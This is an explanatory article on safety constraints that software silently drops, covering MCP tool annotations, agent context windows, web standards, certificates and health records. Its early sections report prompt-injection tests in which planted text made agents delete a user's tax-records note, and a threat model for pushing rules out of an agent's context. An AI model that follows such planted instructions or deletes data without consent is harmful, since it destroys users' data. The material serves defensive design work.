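# Safety constraints that are silently dropped by software that does not understand them

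## What it means for a safety constraint to be silently dropped

A safety constraint is a statement that accompanies data, a model or a tool and limits what anyone may do with it. A downloadable AI model may come with a policy that rules out certain uses, and a file-deletion tool may come with a warning that it destroys data. Such statements are usually optional metadata, which is data that describes other data, such as the date stored in a photo file. Software that does not recognize a constraint tends to ignore it without reporting that it has done so.

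In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test server with a `delete_note` tool marked as destructive. They connected it to the coding agent opencode and to four software kits for building agents. When the user asked for an old draft to be deleted, all five deleted it without asking for confirmation. In further runs on the four kits, the researchers planted text telling the model to also delete a note titled "tax records 2025", and all 180 of the planted deletions that models attempted on this server went through. The researchers also read the source code of 41 popular open-source programs that run agents. In 39 of them, the destructive mark did not change how an ordinary call was handled. Of these, 7 ask the user regardless of the mark, and 32 have no approval step by default.

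### Agents, tool calls and context windows

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads the task and proposes a step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Most steps are tool calls. The model writes a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, for instance `get_weather` with the location "New York", and ordinary code runs the tool.

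Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. The host is the application that runs the model, and a server is a program that offers the model tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard, specifies that a server describes each tool with a name, a description, a schema for its inputs and optional annotations about its behaviour, such as the destructive mark.

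A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Long jobs outgrow the window, so the host's code selects, cuts and summarises earlier material before each step. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains a code repository under the instruction not to delete release files unless a certain check succeeds. Comments, logs and notes pile up, and by the time a routine clean-up request arrives, the instruction may be missing from the text the model receives, even though it is still in the full history and no attacker has interfered.

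### The stages of a constraint

The receiver is the component that gets a constraint and should act on it. Intermediaries, such as a gateway or a model that writes summaries for other models, may pass data between the constraint's author and the receiver. For the destructive mark, the receiver is the host, and the mark has to get through six stages.

1. Declared: the server's author sets a field, `destructiveHint`, to true.
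2. Carried: the server sends the field to the host in its list of tools, perhaps through a gateway.
3. Parsed: a library inside the host turns the incoming text into a data structure.
4. Understood: some code in the host has a branch for that field.
5. Enforced: that branch holds the call back until the user agrees.
6. Reported: the user, the operator or the author learns whether the constraint took effect.

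The idea of a rule that follows information is much older than agents. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it "putting strings on information". Their example was a taxpayer who gives income figures to an adviser but wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They thought few computer systems could do this, and that the mechanisms in those systems were incomplete. One such system, ADEPT, gave each new file the highest secrecy classification found among its inputs.

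A constraint can be lost at the second stage, in transit. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied agents that summarise their work for the next agent. The summaries tended to lose phrases such as "for the scheduler only". On a scale where 1 means that every such phrase survived word for word, open-ended summaries scored about 0.80 and summaries with a 25-word limit about 0.57, while the survival of task facts stayed close to its maximum. The next agent cannot detect the loss, because a fact that has lost its rule looks the same as one that never had a rule.

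A constraint can also arrive intact and go unrecognised. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, from the project's official TypeScript library, lists five annotation fields and uses a setting, `$strip`, that makes the parser discard any others. Developers have proposed several new annotations, including `secretHint`. A host built on the current schema would lose such a field before its own code could read it.

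In the remaining kind of loss, the receiver recognises the constraint but treats it as advice. For MCP annotations this is deliberate. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March blog post that every annotation is a hint, which each host may weigh according to how far it trusts the server, and that hard guarantees belong in network controls or sandboxes. A rule written into a model's instructions works in much the same way, since the model reads it but nothing compels the model to follow it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. In one model, Mistral Large 3, obedience to prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, while obedience to positive requirements stayed at 100%, so an operator who monitored only the requirements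 would miss the decline.

These losses need different fixes. Improving how the receiving software interprets rules doesn't help if a summary has already left the rule out. Reliable delivery doesn't solve the problem either when the software receives the rule but treats it as a suggestion.

### Open or closed, silent or loud

A component that cannot check or apply a constraint may fail open, which means it goes ahead anyway, or fail closed, which means it refuses. Either kind of failure may be loud, meaning that the constraint's author, operator or user can see it, or silent, meaning that none of them can.

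| | Silent | Loud |
|---|---|---|
| Fails open | A tool that drops databases asks the user to confirm through the host. If the host cannot relay the question, the tool drops the database anyway. | A strong padlock secures a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the broken cabinet gives the theft away. |
| Fails closed | An agent leaves the forbidden part out of a database query and answers from the rest without comment. | A destructive tool returns an error: it needs a host that can ask the user, and it has done nothing. |

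The top left cell is silent degradation, the main subject here. Yao and colleagues found that database tool in MCP's official registry. By default, several well-known hosts, including Cline and LibreChat, neither relay such questions nor prompt the user themselves, so the tool's confirmation step never runs on them. The tool in the opposite corner differs only in what its author wrote for hosts that cannot prompt the user.

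In the bottom left cell, nothing forbidden gets out, but the user receives "a plausible but misleading answer", as *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) warns in its design advice for agents that query company data. It recommends rejecting the request or explaining the gap. The policy language in *Environment Steering* (2026) similarly has an option that aborts a policy-breaking query with an explicit signal instead of silently filtering out the offending rows.

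The padlock comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who discussed whether reliably recording a breach could replace preventing it. They noted that computer systems rarely took this approach, because a clever attacker can undo the traces. This is less of a concern when software drops a rule because it doesn't understand it, since nobody is trying to hide anything. But a component can only report a rule that it detected. A parser that discards unknown fields without logging them rules out the top right cell before anything could be reported.

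Standards can set separate rules for whether software fails closed and whether it fails loudly. For one kind of malformed tool definition, the Model Context Protocol requires hosts on its web transport to leave the tool out of the list but only recommends that they log a warning.

### Why restrictions differ from features

Most software skips what it does not recognise, which works well for new features. Suppose a host can read, write, delete and send files, and a server offers a fifth action, translate. The author of a file also adds a restriction that forbids deleting or sending that file.

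| New element | Allowed actions if the host understands it | Allowed actions if the host ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: translate | read, write, delete, send, translate | read, write, delete, send |
| Restriction: no delete, no send | read, write | read, write, delete, send |

In both rows, the host runs the same code, which skips unknown elements. Let A be the host's existing actions, G the actions a feature adds, and F the actions a restriction forbids. If the host ignores the feature, it allows A instead of A ∪ G, so the user has less function than the file's author offered and will probably notice. If it ignores the restriction, it allows A instead of A \ F, so it has more permission than the author granted, even though everything appears to work.

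Santos-Grueiro treats a rule that comes out weaker than its source as a security failure, and one that comes out stricter as a loss of availability, which matches the table. A weaker rule permits more, but that does not necessarily lead to harm. In a controlled test of 90 runs, no model proposed an unsafe action, so the absence of a rule did not by itself produce bad behaviour. But without the rule, the user loses the assurance that the forbidden action cannot happen and has to depend on how the model happens to behave.

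Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, gave a formal test for languages that decide who may do what. Rank refusal below grant, and write q ⊑ q′ when the request q′ contains all the information in q and possibly more. A language is safe if, for every policy p,

q ⊑ q′ implies p(q) ≤ p(q′).

The test is that a request with missing information gets access only if the complete request would too. Their example is a university that lets people enrol in courses if they are not faculty. A system that has not checked whether someone is faculty, and reads the gap as "no", may let a faculty member enrol. Optional safety metadata fails the same test whenever a receiver reads missing metadata as "no restriction", because removing the metadata then turns a refusal into a grant.

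Whether a constraint is empty or missing can change what a format permits. *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (Blaze et al., 1999) specifies a language for statements of the form "this key may do that, under these conditions". An empty conditions field yields the minimum level of trust, but a missing one yields the maximum. A signature over the statement's text would reveal that an intermediary had removed the field, but it would not protect against an author forgetting to include it.

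### Fail-safe defaults

The classical answer is fail-safe defaults, a design principle that Saltzer and Schroeder list among their eight and credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system denies access unless its rules specifically allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, and people who cannot do their work complain quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

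The principle still works when a rule is lost in transit if that rule is a permission, because the receiver refuses access without it. It doesn't help when the receiver allows access by default and the metadata list the exceptions, as with a usage policy on a model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) follows the principle in its specification, where a tool with no annotations counts as destructive. But its maintainers concede that hosts vary in how strictly they honour these cautious defaults, and a default in a specification has no effect on a host that never checks it.

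Refusal can also be unsafe. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. A door that stayed locked both ways would be secure but dangerous. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* develops the objection for software that controls physical things. Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that the purpose of a system is to use information, so a refused user is no worse off than before. But in the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection, and the heaters rebooted repeatedly to try to restore it until the heating shut down. Only manual intervention fixed the problem. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, the pilots tried to override the anti-stall software and could not. Refusing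 is nearly always the less harmful mistake for a tool that deletes files, but if a tool opens a valve or restores a backup, somebody has to decide case by case which failure is worse.

### Incomprehension, removal and false declarations

Everything so far assumes honest parties. Yao and colleagues explicitly assume that the server and the host both behave as designed, and that the danger comes from a model that misreads its task or follows planted instructions. This kind of honest failure to understand is the main subject here, and it differs from two related problems.

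A constraint can be removed deliberately, as when someone strips the record of origin from an AI-generated image to pass it off as a photograph. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau et al., 2026), which describes a product of the data company Redpanda, treats even the agent as untrusted, because a capable agent can work around any rule that passes through it. A declaration can also be false. For example, a server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi drew a similar distinction when they wrote that requests in a safe language need only "tell no lies", whereas those in an unsafe language must also tell the whole truth. A receiver that understands every field can still be deceived, and detecting a false declaration requires evidence about the server from another source.

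Removal and incomprehension are harder to distinguish in practice, because the receiver detects no rule in either case. In Santos-Grueiro's threat model, an outsider who controls only the length and timing of comments can try to push an instruction out of an agent's context window. Routine logs can also push it out without any outsider, and the host's code works as its developers intended in both cases.

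## The web rule that unknown elements are ignored

A must-ignore rule requires protocol receivers to skip any element they do not recognise and process the rest. Web formats have used this rule for decades, and newer protocols have adopted it. The parser setting that discards unknown annotation fields in the Model Context Protocol is a recent example.

### How a parser skips an element

XML is a text format in which named elements nest inside one another. *Writing Backwards Compatible XML Schema 1.0 Schemas Using the XML Ignore Rule* gives the rule for XML in five steps, roughly as follows.

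1. The receiver lists every element and attribute name in its own version of the format.
2. It walks through the incoming document from the top.
3. It removes any attribute whose name is not on the list.
4. It removes any element whose name is not on the list, along with everything inside that element.
5. It checks what is left against its own version of the format and processes it.

Suppose a sender sends `<DoSomething><DidSomething>123</DidSomething></DoSomething>` to a receiver that has only `DoSomething` on its list. After step 4, the receiver holds `<DoSomething></DoSomething>`, a valid document with no sign that anything was removed.

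An HTML browser ignores an unfamiliar tag but keeps the text inside it, which a reader still wants to see. *Versioning XML Languages* (Orchard and Walsh, 2003) calls this behaviour "Must Ignore Container" and the XML behaviour, which ignores the contents too, "Must Ignore All". For example, a browser too old to support the `iframe` element, which shows one page inside another, skips the tag but parses any markup the author put inside, which can serve as a fallback. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, sends metadata with each page in named lines called headers, and a browser skips the headers it does not recognise.

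Orchard and Walsh set two limits on ignoring unknown elements. A receiver must reject the whole message if the outermost element is unknown, and a program that forwards a message should preserve the parts it ignored, since the next receiver may recognise them.

### The case for ignoring

Orchard and Walsh wrote their paper as a draft for the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which had not endorsed it. They started from the premise that nobody can upgrade every program on the internet at once. If each document carries a single version number and receivers reject versions they do not know, every change to the format forces everyone to upgrade together. In their example, a later version of a message format adds a `priority` element. Under the must-ignore rule, an old receiver still fulfils the request, though perhaps later than the sender wanted. Orchard and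 Walsh think this is often better than an error.

They also argue that a program has to ignore an element it has never seen, because it cannot interpret it. But the program could instead refuse the message, and they allow for this with a must-understand flag that overrides the rule.

Another of Orchard and Walsh's examples is closer to a restriction. A client gives a service a callback address, and a later version of the format adds an `expires` element giving the time after which the address is no longer valid. An old receiver ignores the element and may call the address after that time. Orchard and Walsh count this change as compatible, but they count a new conversation identifier as incompatible because callbacks without it are invalid. The difference is whether the exchange still works, and it usually does when a receiver ignores a restriction.

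Participants on a W3C mailing list debated this rule in January 2004 while discussing a language for describing web services. Orchard (2004) argued that people who add an optional extension need an assurance that older software will not "fall over and die", and that this approach had worked very well for HTML and HTTP headers. Mischkinsky (2004), who worked at Oracle, replied that compatibility in this sense only means that the infrastructure keeps running, and that whether something is safe to ignore depends on what it is. As an example, he said he would be more than happy for others to ignore an "already paid" field he had added, presumably because they might then pay him twice.

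### The robustness principle and its revision

People often confuse the must-ignore rule with the robustness principle. Under the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they receive. A 1996 restatement added that implementers should silently discard faulty input when in doubt.

Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), argue that tolerating unexpected input is no longer best practice in all scenarios. When other programs tolerate a bug, it stays in use until every new program has to accommodate it. For example, so many servers dropped a secure connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty extension that the makers of client software had to arrange their messages to avoid it. Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable outcomes. If most existing software is strict, a faulty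 new program fails at once and its developers fix it, but if most is lenient, faulty programs work and everyone else has to stay lenient. They recommend treating conditions that a specification does not cover as fatal errors and reporting them to whoever made the mistake.

This does not count against the must-ignore rule itself. Thomson and Schinazi distinguish designed extensibility from tolerance. If a protocol has clear rules for new elements, then new elements are expected input. But clear rules do not ensure that a restriction is enforced. Every browser can follow the specification exactly and still skip the same safety rule, which leaves no error for better specifications and prompt updates to correct. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some people doubted that it applied in all situations. Thomson and Schinazi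 limit their advice to software that people can update.

### Four restrictions in browsers

The table lists four restrictions that a website can send to a browser. The hash function `sha999` is made up and stands for one that no browser supports yet.

| What the site sends | Browser that supports it | Browser that does not |
|---|---|---|
| `X-Frame-Options: ALLOW-FROM https://example.com/` | Firefox 69 lets only example.com show the page in a frame. | Current browsers let any site show the page in a frame. |
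| `<iframe sandbox src="comments.html">` | Chrome 4, Safari 5, Internet Explorer 10, Firefox 17 and later versions turn off scripts and forms in the framed page. | Earlier versions run the framed page with scripts and forms. |
| `Content-Security-Policy: default-src https: …; block-all-mixed-content` | The browser blocks any part of a secure page that would arrive unencrypted. | An older Firefox skips the second rule and applies the first. |
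| `<script src="…" integrity="sha999-…">` | A future browser would block the script if someone had altered it. | Current browsers run the script unchecked. |

The `X-Frame-Options` header defends against clickjacking, in which an attacker loads another site's page in a transparent frame, so that users who think they are clicking on the attacker's page press a button on the hidden one. *HTTP Header Field X-Frame-Options* (Ross and Gondrom, 2013) documents three values. `DENY` forbids all framing, `SAMEORIGIN` allows it only within the same site, and `ALLOW-FROM` allows it only on one named site. `ALLOW-FROM` began as an extension in Internet Explorer, and a user complained to Chromium (2012) that Chrome 19 did not support it. Firefox supported it for a time. In the bug report *Misleading console message for X-Frame-Options Allow-From mismatch*, ericlaw1979 describes Firefox correctly blocking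 a frame on the wrong site and objects only to the wording of the error. Mozilla's developers closed the report by removing `ALLOW-FROM` from Firefox 70.

WHATWG's *Document lifecycle*, part of the current HTML standard maintained by a group of browser makers, specifies that `ALLOW-FROM` "is not to be implemented" and that a page sending this value can be embedded by any site. Chromium's *X-Frame-Options invalid values*, a shared browser test, checks for the same result with the exact header in the table. MDN's *X-Frame-Options header*, part of Mozilla's reference for web developers, warns that modern browsers "will ignore the header completely". A site that changed nothing therefore lost its protection when its visitors updated their browsers. Firefox writes an "Invalid X-Frame-Options" warning to its developer console, but visitors rarely look there, and the warning does not reach the site's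 operator.

Browser makers could have treated the value as `DENY` instead. That would have broken legitimate framing on example.com, and the site's owner would have seen from the breakage that the header needed changing. Ross and Gondrom already require browsers to treat `SAMEORIGIN` as `DENY` when they cannot reliably compare the two sites. WHATWG's rules also forbid framing when a header combines `SAMEORIGIN` with an invalid value, but allow it when the invalid value appears alone. The recommended replacement is `frame-ancestors`, a rule in the Content Security Policy header.

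**The sandbox attribute.** WHATWG's *The iframe element* specifies that an `iframe` with this attribute treats the framed page as coming from a separate origin and disables its scripts and forms, among other things. When Ian Hickson, the editor of HTML, proposed the attribute in 2008, Atkins (2008) called it "useless in practice" because sites would have to filter untrusted content on the server anyway as long as old browsers existed. Hickson (2009) answered that a site could do both, and that the attribute was meant as an extra layer of defence, not a complete solution. Both accepted that old browsers would ignore the attribute, and Hickson's answer implies that a site could not depend on it alone.

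Atkins had suggested a new `<sandbox>` element with a filtered `iframe` inside, so that an old browser would ignore the unknown tag and show the filtered version. Zelechovski proposed putting the untrusted content in a new attribute, which old browsers would ignore, and using the ordinary `src` address for an error page. The standard now has an attribute, `srcdoc`, that can work this way. According to WHATWG's compatibility lists, Chrome, Safari and Firefox all gained `sandbox` at least one version before `srcdoc`, so any version of these browsers that can read `srcdoc` content can also restrict it.

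Hickson (2010) also tried a new file type for sandboxed HTML, which old browsers were supposed to fail to load because they did not recognise it. But Rossi, writing for Microsoft in *ISSUE-166*, pointed out that Internet Explorer 6 guessed a file's type from its contents, so it recognised the HTML and ran it without restrictions. Rossi warned that advertising the type as fail-closed would give developers a false sense of security. Hickson removed the type from the specification in October 2011, in a change titled *Drop text/html-sandboxed*.

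Ignoring an unfamiliar keyword in the `sandbox` attribute is safer than ignoring the whole attribute. Keywords such as `allow-scripts` restore permissions that `sandbox` removes, so a browser that skips an unfamiliar keyword leaves that feature switched off. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder described, and it works only if the browser recognises `sandbox`.

**Content Security Policy** is a header that lists rules, called directives, about what a page may load and do. An unknown directive does not weaken the ones around it. An early specification, Mozilla's *Security/CSP/Spec*, had browsers skip an unrecognised directive up to the next semicolon and log a warning that named it. The tests that browser makers share still cover this skipping. WPT's *Parsing* sets the policy `img-src 'none'; aaa;` and checks that the browser still blocks an image despite the meaningless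 second directive.

The site may still get a misleading account of what the browser applied. A bug report to Mozilla describes a site whose policy included two directives that Firefox did not then recognise, `upgrade-insecure-requests` and `block-all-mixed-content`. When Firefox blocked a file under a different directive, it sent the site a violation report whose `original-policy` field omitted both. An operator could have worked out which protections were not running by comparing this field with the real header, but Firefox sent the report only because it had blocked that file.

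Many sites load scripts from other companies' servers. The `integrity` attribute contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the expected file, so that the browser can refuse a script that does not match. *Subresource Integrity* (Braun, 2026), the current draft, requires browsers to support three hash functions (SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512). The browser first discards any hash that uses another function. If none remain, the check returns "true", as though the file had matched, and the browser accepts the script even if someone has altered it.

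Braun's draft justifies this on the grounds that page authors should be able to adopt stronger hash functions without waiting for old browsers to disappear. They can also list two hashes, and each browser then uses the strongest it supports. The draft advises browser makers to retire hash functions that prove insecure, so a page whose only hash uses a retired function would lose its check without any change to the page, much as sites lost `ALLOW-FROM`.

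The same draft also contains a stricter option. With the header `Integrity-Policy: blocked-destinations=(script), endpoints=(integrity-endpoint)`, the browser blocks an external script that has no usable hash and sends the site a report. This includes a script whose only hash is unsupported, which would run without the header. But older browsers ignore the header itself. In July 2025, Kilic (2025) proposed adding it to Firefox for scripts in *Intent to prototype and ship*. By then, Chrome was already shipping it and developers had implemented it for WebKit, the engine behind Safari.

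### Constraints in an identity request

The designers of an OpenID extension for verified identity data faced the same choice for requests. In OpenID Connect, a website asks an identity provider for facts about a user. The extension also lets the website ask for facts verified in a particular way, for example under a certain legal framework or from a certain type of document. The issue *How to treat unknown identifiers in claims parameter*, in their public tracker, is about whether a provider that does not recognise the framework or document type should send whatever data it has or return an error.

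One participant called ignoring such constraints "an invitation for disaster". The website would get results it had not asked for. Even if the response included the true framework, the website might not check it, because it would assume that the results matched its request. It could find out only by trial and error which constraints the provider had applied. Another participant, who was building an implementation, added that partial data would be of no use to the website, so there was no point in releasing the user's information. Ignoring the constraints therefore harms the user's privacy, in addition to creating the risk that the website relies on weak evidence.

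A third comment defended the usual practice, in which providers ignore fields they do not understand so that new ones can be added without breaking existing deployments. But it accepted that a provider could reasonably return an error when it does not understand the value of a required field, and gave the legal framework as a likely case. This narrows the dispute, since both sides could keep the must-ignore rule for additions to the format and still have providers refuse requests whose conditions they cannot evaluate.

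The proposed solution was a set of errors of the form `xyz_not_supported`. These would let a website tell whether a provider understood the request but had no matching data, or did not understand the request at all. In the first case, the website might ask the user for another document. In the second, it would have to change the request or find another provider. The group marked the issue as resolved after a participant submitted a change to the text.

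### The AG-UI draft rules

AG-UI is a protocol between AI agents and the applications in which people use them. An agent sends the application, or client, a stream of events, such as pieces of a message or notices of a tool call. A 2026 AG-UI draft, which the protocol's developers have not yet ratified, specifies how a client handles material it does not recognise.

The draft treats unknown event types and properties differently from known fields with invalid values. An unknown event type or property must not stop the run, because the sender may be using a newer version. But if `messageId` contains a number where the protocol requires text, the client must stop the run and must not repair the value. A developer who gives a defined safety field a value of the wrong type will therefore find out when the run fails, but if they misspell the field's name, the client removes it as an unknown property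 and the run continues.

The client drops an entire event if it does not recognise the type. In other events, what it removes depends on where the unknown material appears. The right-hand column shows how the rule would affect a hypothetical restriction added in a later version.

| Position of the unknown material | What the client removes | Effect on a restriction there |
|---|---|---|
| Optional field | That field only | The content survives without its restriction. |
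| Required field | The whole value that contains the field | The content disappears with its restriction. |
| Item in a list | That item only | The other items survive without it. |

In the draft's example of a required field, a picture or other media item has a source of an unknown kind. The client removes the entire item, because an item without a source would count as malformed and stop the run. A protocol designer could use this deliberately by putting a restriction in a required position around the content it governs. An old client would then drop both together, as an old browser does with `srcdoc`. If the restriction were an optional "ask the user first" field, the client would drop only that field and keep the content.

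The draft recommends, but does not require, that a client log a warning about what it removed. The client must remove unknown properties before the application's own code receives the event, so the application cannot check for a restriction that the client library is too old to recognise. Add-on code that translates between versions runs earlier and can still read the field. Before sending its input to the agent, the client must also remove anything it does not recognise, so a new restriction set by the application may never leave the user's machine.

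Current software does not fully follow the draft. The Python and .NET kits keep unknown properties and have no later stage that removes them, and the reference implementation stops the run when it meets an unknown value in a field with a fixed list of options, such as a message's role. AG-UI's developers treat both behaviors as gaps to close, with good reason for ordinary additions, since an old client should not crash over a new kind of role. But both behaviors are safer than the draft's rule when the addition is a restriction, because the application can still read a restriction that was kept, and somebody can see that a run has stopped.

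## Flags that tell a receiver to refuse what it does not understand

A must-understand flag is an exception to the must-ignore rule. The sender sets it on an element that is not safe to skip, and a receiver that does not recognise that element must refuse the message instead of processing the rest. In *mustUnderstand attribute*, Wachob suggested such a flag in 2005 for XRI, an identifier standard, and named security features as a good use for it. Existing designs differ in how much the receiver refuses and in whether anyone learns of the refusal.

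### SOAP headers

SOAP is an XML message format for web services. A message has a body, which holds the content, and a header made up of separate blocks. The sender can address each block to the final receiver or to an intermediary, and can set `mustUnderstand="true"` on it. *SOAP Version 1.2 Part 1* (Gudgin, Hadley and colleagues, 2007) requires a receiver to behave as if it took these steps in order.

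1. It works out which roles it plays for this message, such as final receiver.
2. It finds every flagged block aimed at those roles.
3. If it does not understand one of them, it returns an error, called a fault, with the code `env:MustUnderstand`, and stops.
4. Otherwise it processes the flagged blocks and, if it is the final receiver, the body.

The receiver finishes checking before it acts, so it cannot carry out part of a message and then find a rule it does not know.

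Gudgin and colleagues give a sample alert that reads "Pick up Mary at school at 2pm", with a header block for its priority and expiry time. The block has no flag, so a receiver may skip it and show the alert after it has expired. If the block had the flag, a receiver that did not understand the block would return a fault. Orchard and Walsh counted an ignored expiry time as a compatible change, but a sender who disagrees can set the flag.

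The fault makes the refusal visible to the sender. In SOAP 1.2, it can list the header blocks the receiver did not understand. Progress' *SOAP-FAULT-MISUNDERSTOOD-HEADER attribute*, from the manual of a business programming language, describes how a client program reads that list.

Under SOAP's definition, a receiver understands a block if its software fully implements the specification behind the name of the block's outermost element. The receiver can therefore miss a restriction that somebody later adds inside a familiar block. Developers on an OASIS mailing list discussed whether an unrecognised inner element should trigger the same fault as an unrecognised block. One objected that some SOAP frameworks process the flag themselves, without calling the code that handles the block.

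The flag also does not detect routing errors, and Gudgin and colleagues did not intend it to. Suppose a company addresses a flagged "remove customer names" block to its gateway, but a misconfigured route sends the message around the gateway. The final receiver gets a flagged block addressed to another node. SOAP does not treat this as an error, so the receiver processes the body with the names still in it.

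### Critical extensions in certificates and tokens

A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a cryptographic key belongs to, for instance, a particular website. In the X.509 format, each extension to the basic certificate has an identifier, a value and a mark that makes it critical or non-critical. An answer on the question site Codidact quotes the rules from RFC 5280, the internet standard for these certificates. Software must reject a certificate with a critical extension that it does not recognise or cannot process. It may ignore a non-critical extension that it does not recognise, but it must process one that it does, so the mark matters only for extensions that the software does not recognise or cannot process.

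The CA signs the whole certificate, so nobody can remove an extension or change its mark without invalidating the signature. But extensions are non-critical unless the CA marks them critical, just as SOAP's flag is off unless the sender sets it. If the author forgets the mark, the must-ignore rule applies.

JOSE, a family of formats for signed and encrypted JSON data, uses a list instead of a mark on each element. Many websites use JOSE tokens to show that a user has logged in. A token's header may include a field named `crit`, which lists the extensions that the recipient has to understand. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-32597*, a vulnerability record, includes a test token with this header:

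`{"alg": "HS256", "crit": ["x-custom-policy"], "x-custom-policy": "require-mfa"}`

The invented policy represents a requirement that the user log in with a second factor, such as a code on a phone. Under RFC 7515, which defines `crit`, a recipient that does not support `x-custom-policy` must treat the token as invalid.

### Instructions in the name: IPv6 and PNG

IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, lets a sender attach options to a packet. A one-byte number identifies each option, and the number's top two bits determine what a computer does if it does not recognise the option. Because the instruction is part of the number, a receiver can follow it without knowing anything else about the option. *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 2017) defines four actions.

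| Top two bits | Action if the option is unknown | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Skip the option and carry on. | Open, silent |
| 01 | Discard the packet. | Closed, silent |
| 10 | Discard the packet and send an error to its source. | Closed, loud |
| 11 | The same, but send no error if the packet went to a group of receivers. | Closed, loud for single receivers |

The exception in the last row keeps one packet from triggering a flood of errors from a large group. None of the values lets a computer keep processing the packet and also report that it skipped something.

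Deering and Hinden give a more selective rule for routing headers, which list the stops a packet has to make. A computer that does not recognise the type of routing header ignores the header if no stops remain. Otherwise it discards the packet and sends an error, because ignoring the header would change where the packet goes.

The PNG image format also puts its instructions in names. A PNG file consists of chunks, each with a four-letter name, and the case of each letter sets a flag.

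| Letter | Upper case | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| First | Critical: a program that does not know the chunk cannot safely show the image and has to report this. | Ancillary: the program may skip the chunk. |
| Second | Public: the chunk belongs to the standard or a public register. | Private: anyone may define the chunk for their own use. |
| Third | Reserved: current files always use upper case. | No meaning yet. |
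| Fourth | Unsafe to copy: an editor that does not know the chunk has to drop it after changing the image. | Safe to copy: the editor may keep it after any change. |

The case of the fourth letter in a chunk's name indicates whether an editor that does not recognize the chunk may copy it into a modified file. A caption in a `tEXt` chunk remains true after somebody brightens the picture, so the name ends in lower case. The provenance standard C2PA stores a record that depends on the exact pixels, so it uses a chunk named `caBX`, which such an editor has to drop. An author could put a usage restriction in a critical chunk to stop programs that do not understand it, but existing viewers would then no longer show the picture.

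### Access decisions and web caches

XACML is a language for access policies. One component evaluates the policy and answers "permit" or "deny", and another, the enforcement point, applies the answer. The policy can attach an obligation to a "permit", such as writing an entry in an audit log. The enforcement point may then grant access only if it understands the obligation and can and will carry it out. Version 3.0 added advice, which has the same form as an obligation, but the enforcement point may ignore it. The policy's author has to choose between the two for each instruction.

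This does not always favour safety. XACML also defines a permit-biased enforcement point, which grants access in every case except a "deny" whose obligations it can fulfil. If a policy denies a request and requires the security office to be notified, a permit-biased enforcement point that does not understand the notification obligation grants access.

RFC 9111, the 2022 standard for HTTP caching, provides a fallback for caches that predate its `must-understand` flag. Web caches keep copies of pages, and how long they may keep a page can depend on its status code, a number that describes the kind of response. A server that uses a new status code can send `Cache-Control: must-understand, no-store`. If a cache supports both `must-understand` and the caching rules for that status code, it ignores `no-store` and keeps a copy. Otherwise it keeps nothing. An older cache that does not recognize `must-understand`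 skips it and follows `no-store`, so it keeps nothing either.

In this design, the old instruction imposes a restriction and the new one relaxes it. An outdated receiver follows only the old instruction, so it is stricter than it needs to be, but the only consequence is that it fetches the page again. The `sandbox` keywords in HTML work the same way. The technique works only if existing receivers already obey an older instruction that is at least as strict as the new rule.

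### A drug order that means "do not take"

The organisation HL7 publishes FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. FHIR's MedicationRequest record normally holds a prescription, but some clinical systems also use it for an instruction that the patient must not take a drug. HL7's *Extensibility* uses this "anti-prescription" as its example of a modifier extension, an added field that changes the meaning of the record around it. Software may skip ordinary extensions, which are in a field named `extension`. Modifier extensions are in a separate field named `modifierExtension`, so a program can tell that it must not skip one even if it does not recognise it.

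HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions*, a guide for programmers who convert FHIR records into a research database format called OMOP, works through an anti-prescription for oxycodone, an opioid. In simplified form, the record is:

```
{ "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "medication": "oxycodone 10 mg",
  "modifierExtension": [ { "url": ".../anti-prescription", "valueBoolean": true } ] }
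```

Three programs might read it as follows.

| Program | What it does | What the database then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the modifier | Treats the record as a negative instruction. | At most a note that the patient must not have oxycodone. |
| Does not know it, but checks for modifiers | Sets the record aside and logs the modifier's address. | Nothing, until a person has reviewed the record. |
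| Does not check for modifiers | Reads an active order for oxycodone. | An entry that the patient was exposed to oxycodone. |

The last program reads the status, the intent and the drug correctly, and the entry it writes looks like any other, so researchers who later count opioid patients will include this patient. The guide recommends a few lines of code that check for a non-empty `modifierExtension` before the program does anything else. The check must cover both the top of the record and its parts.

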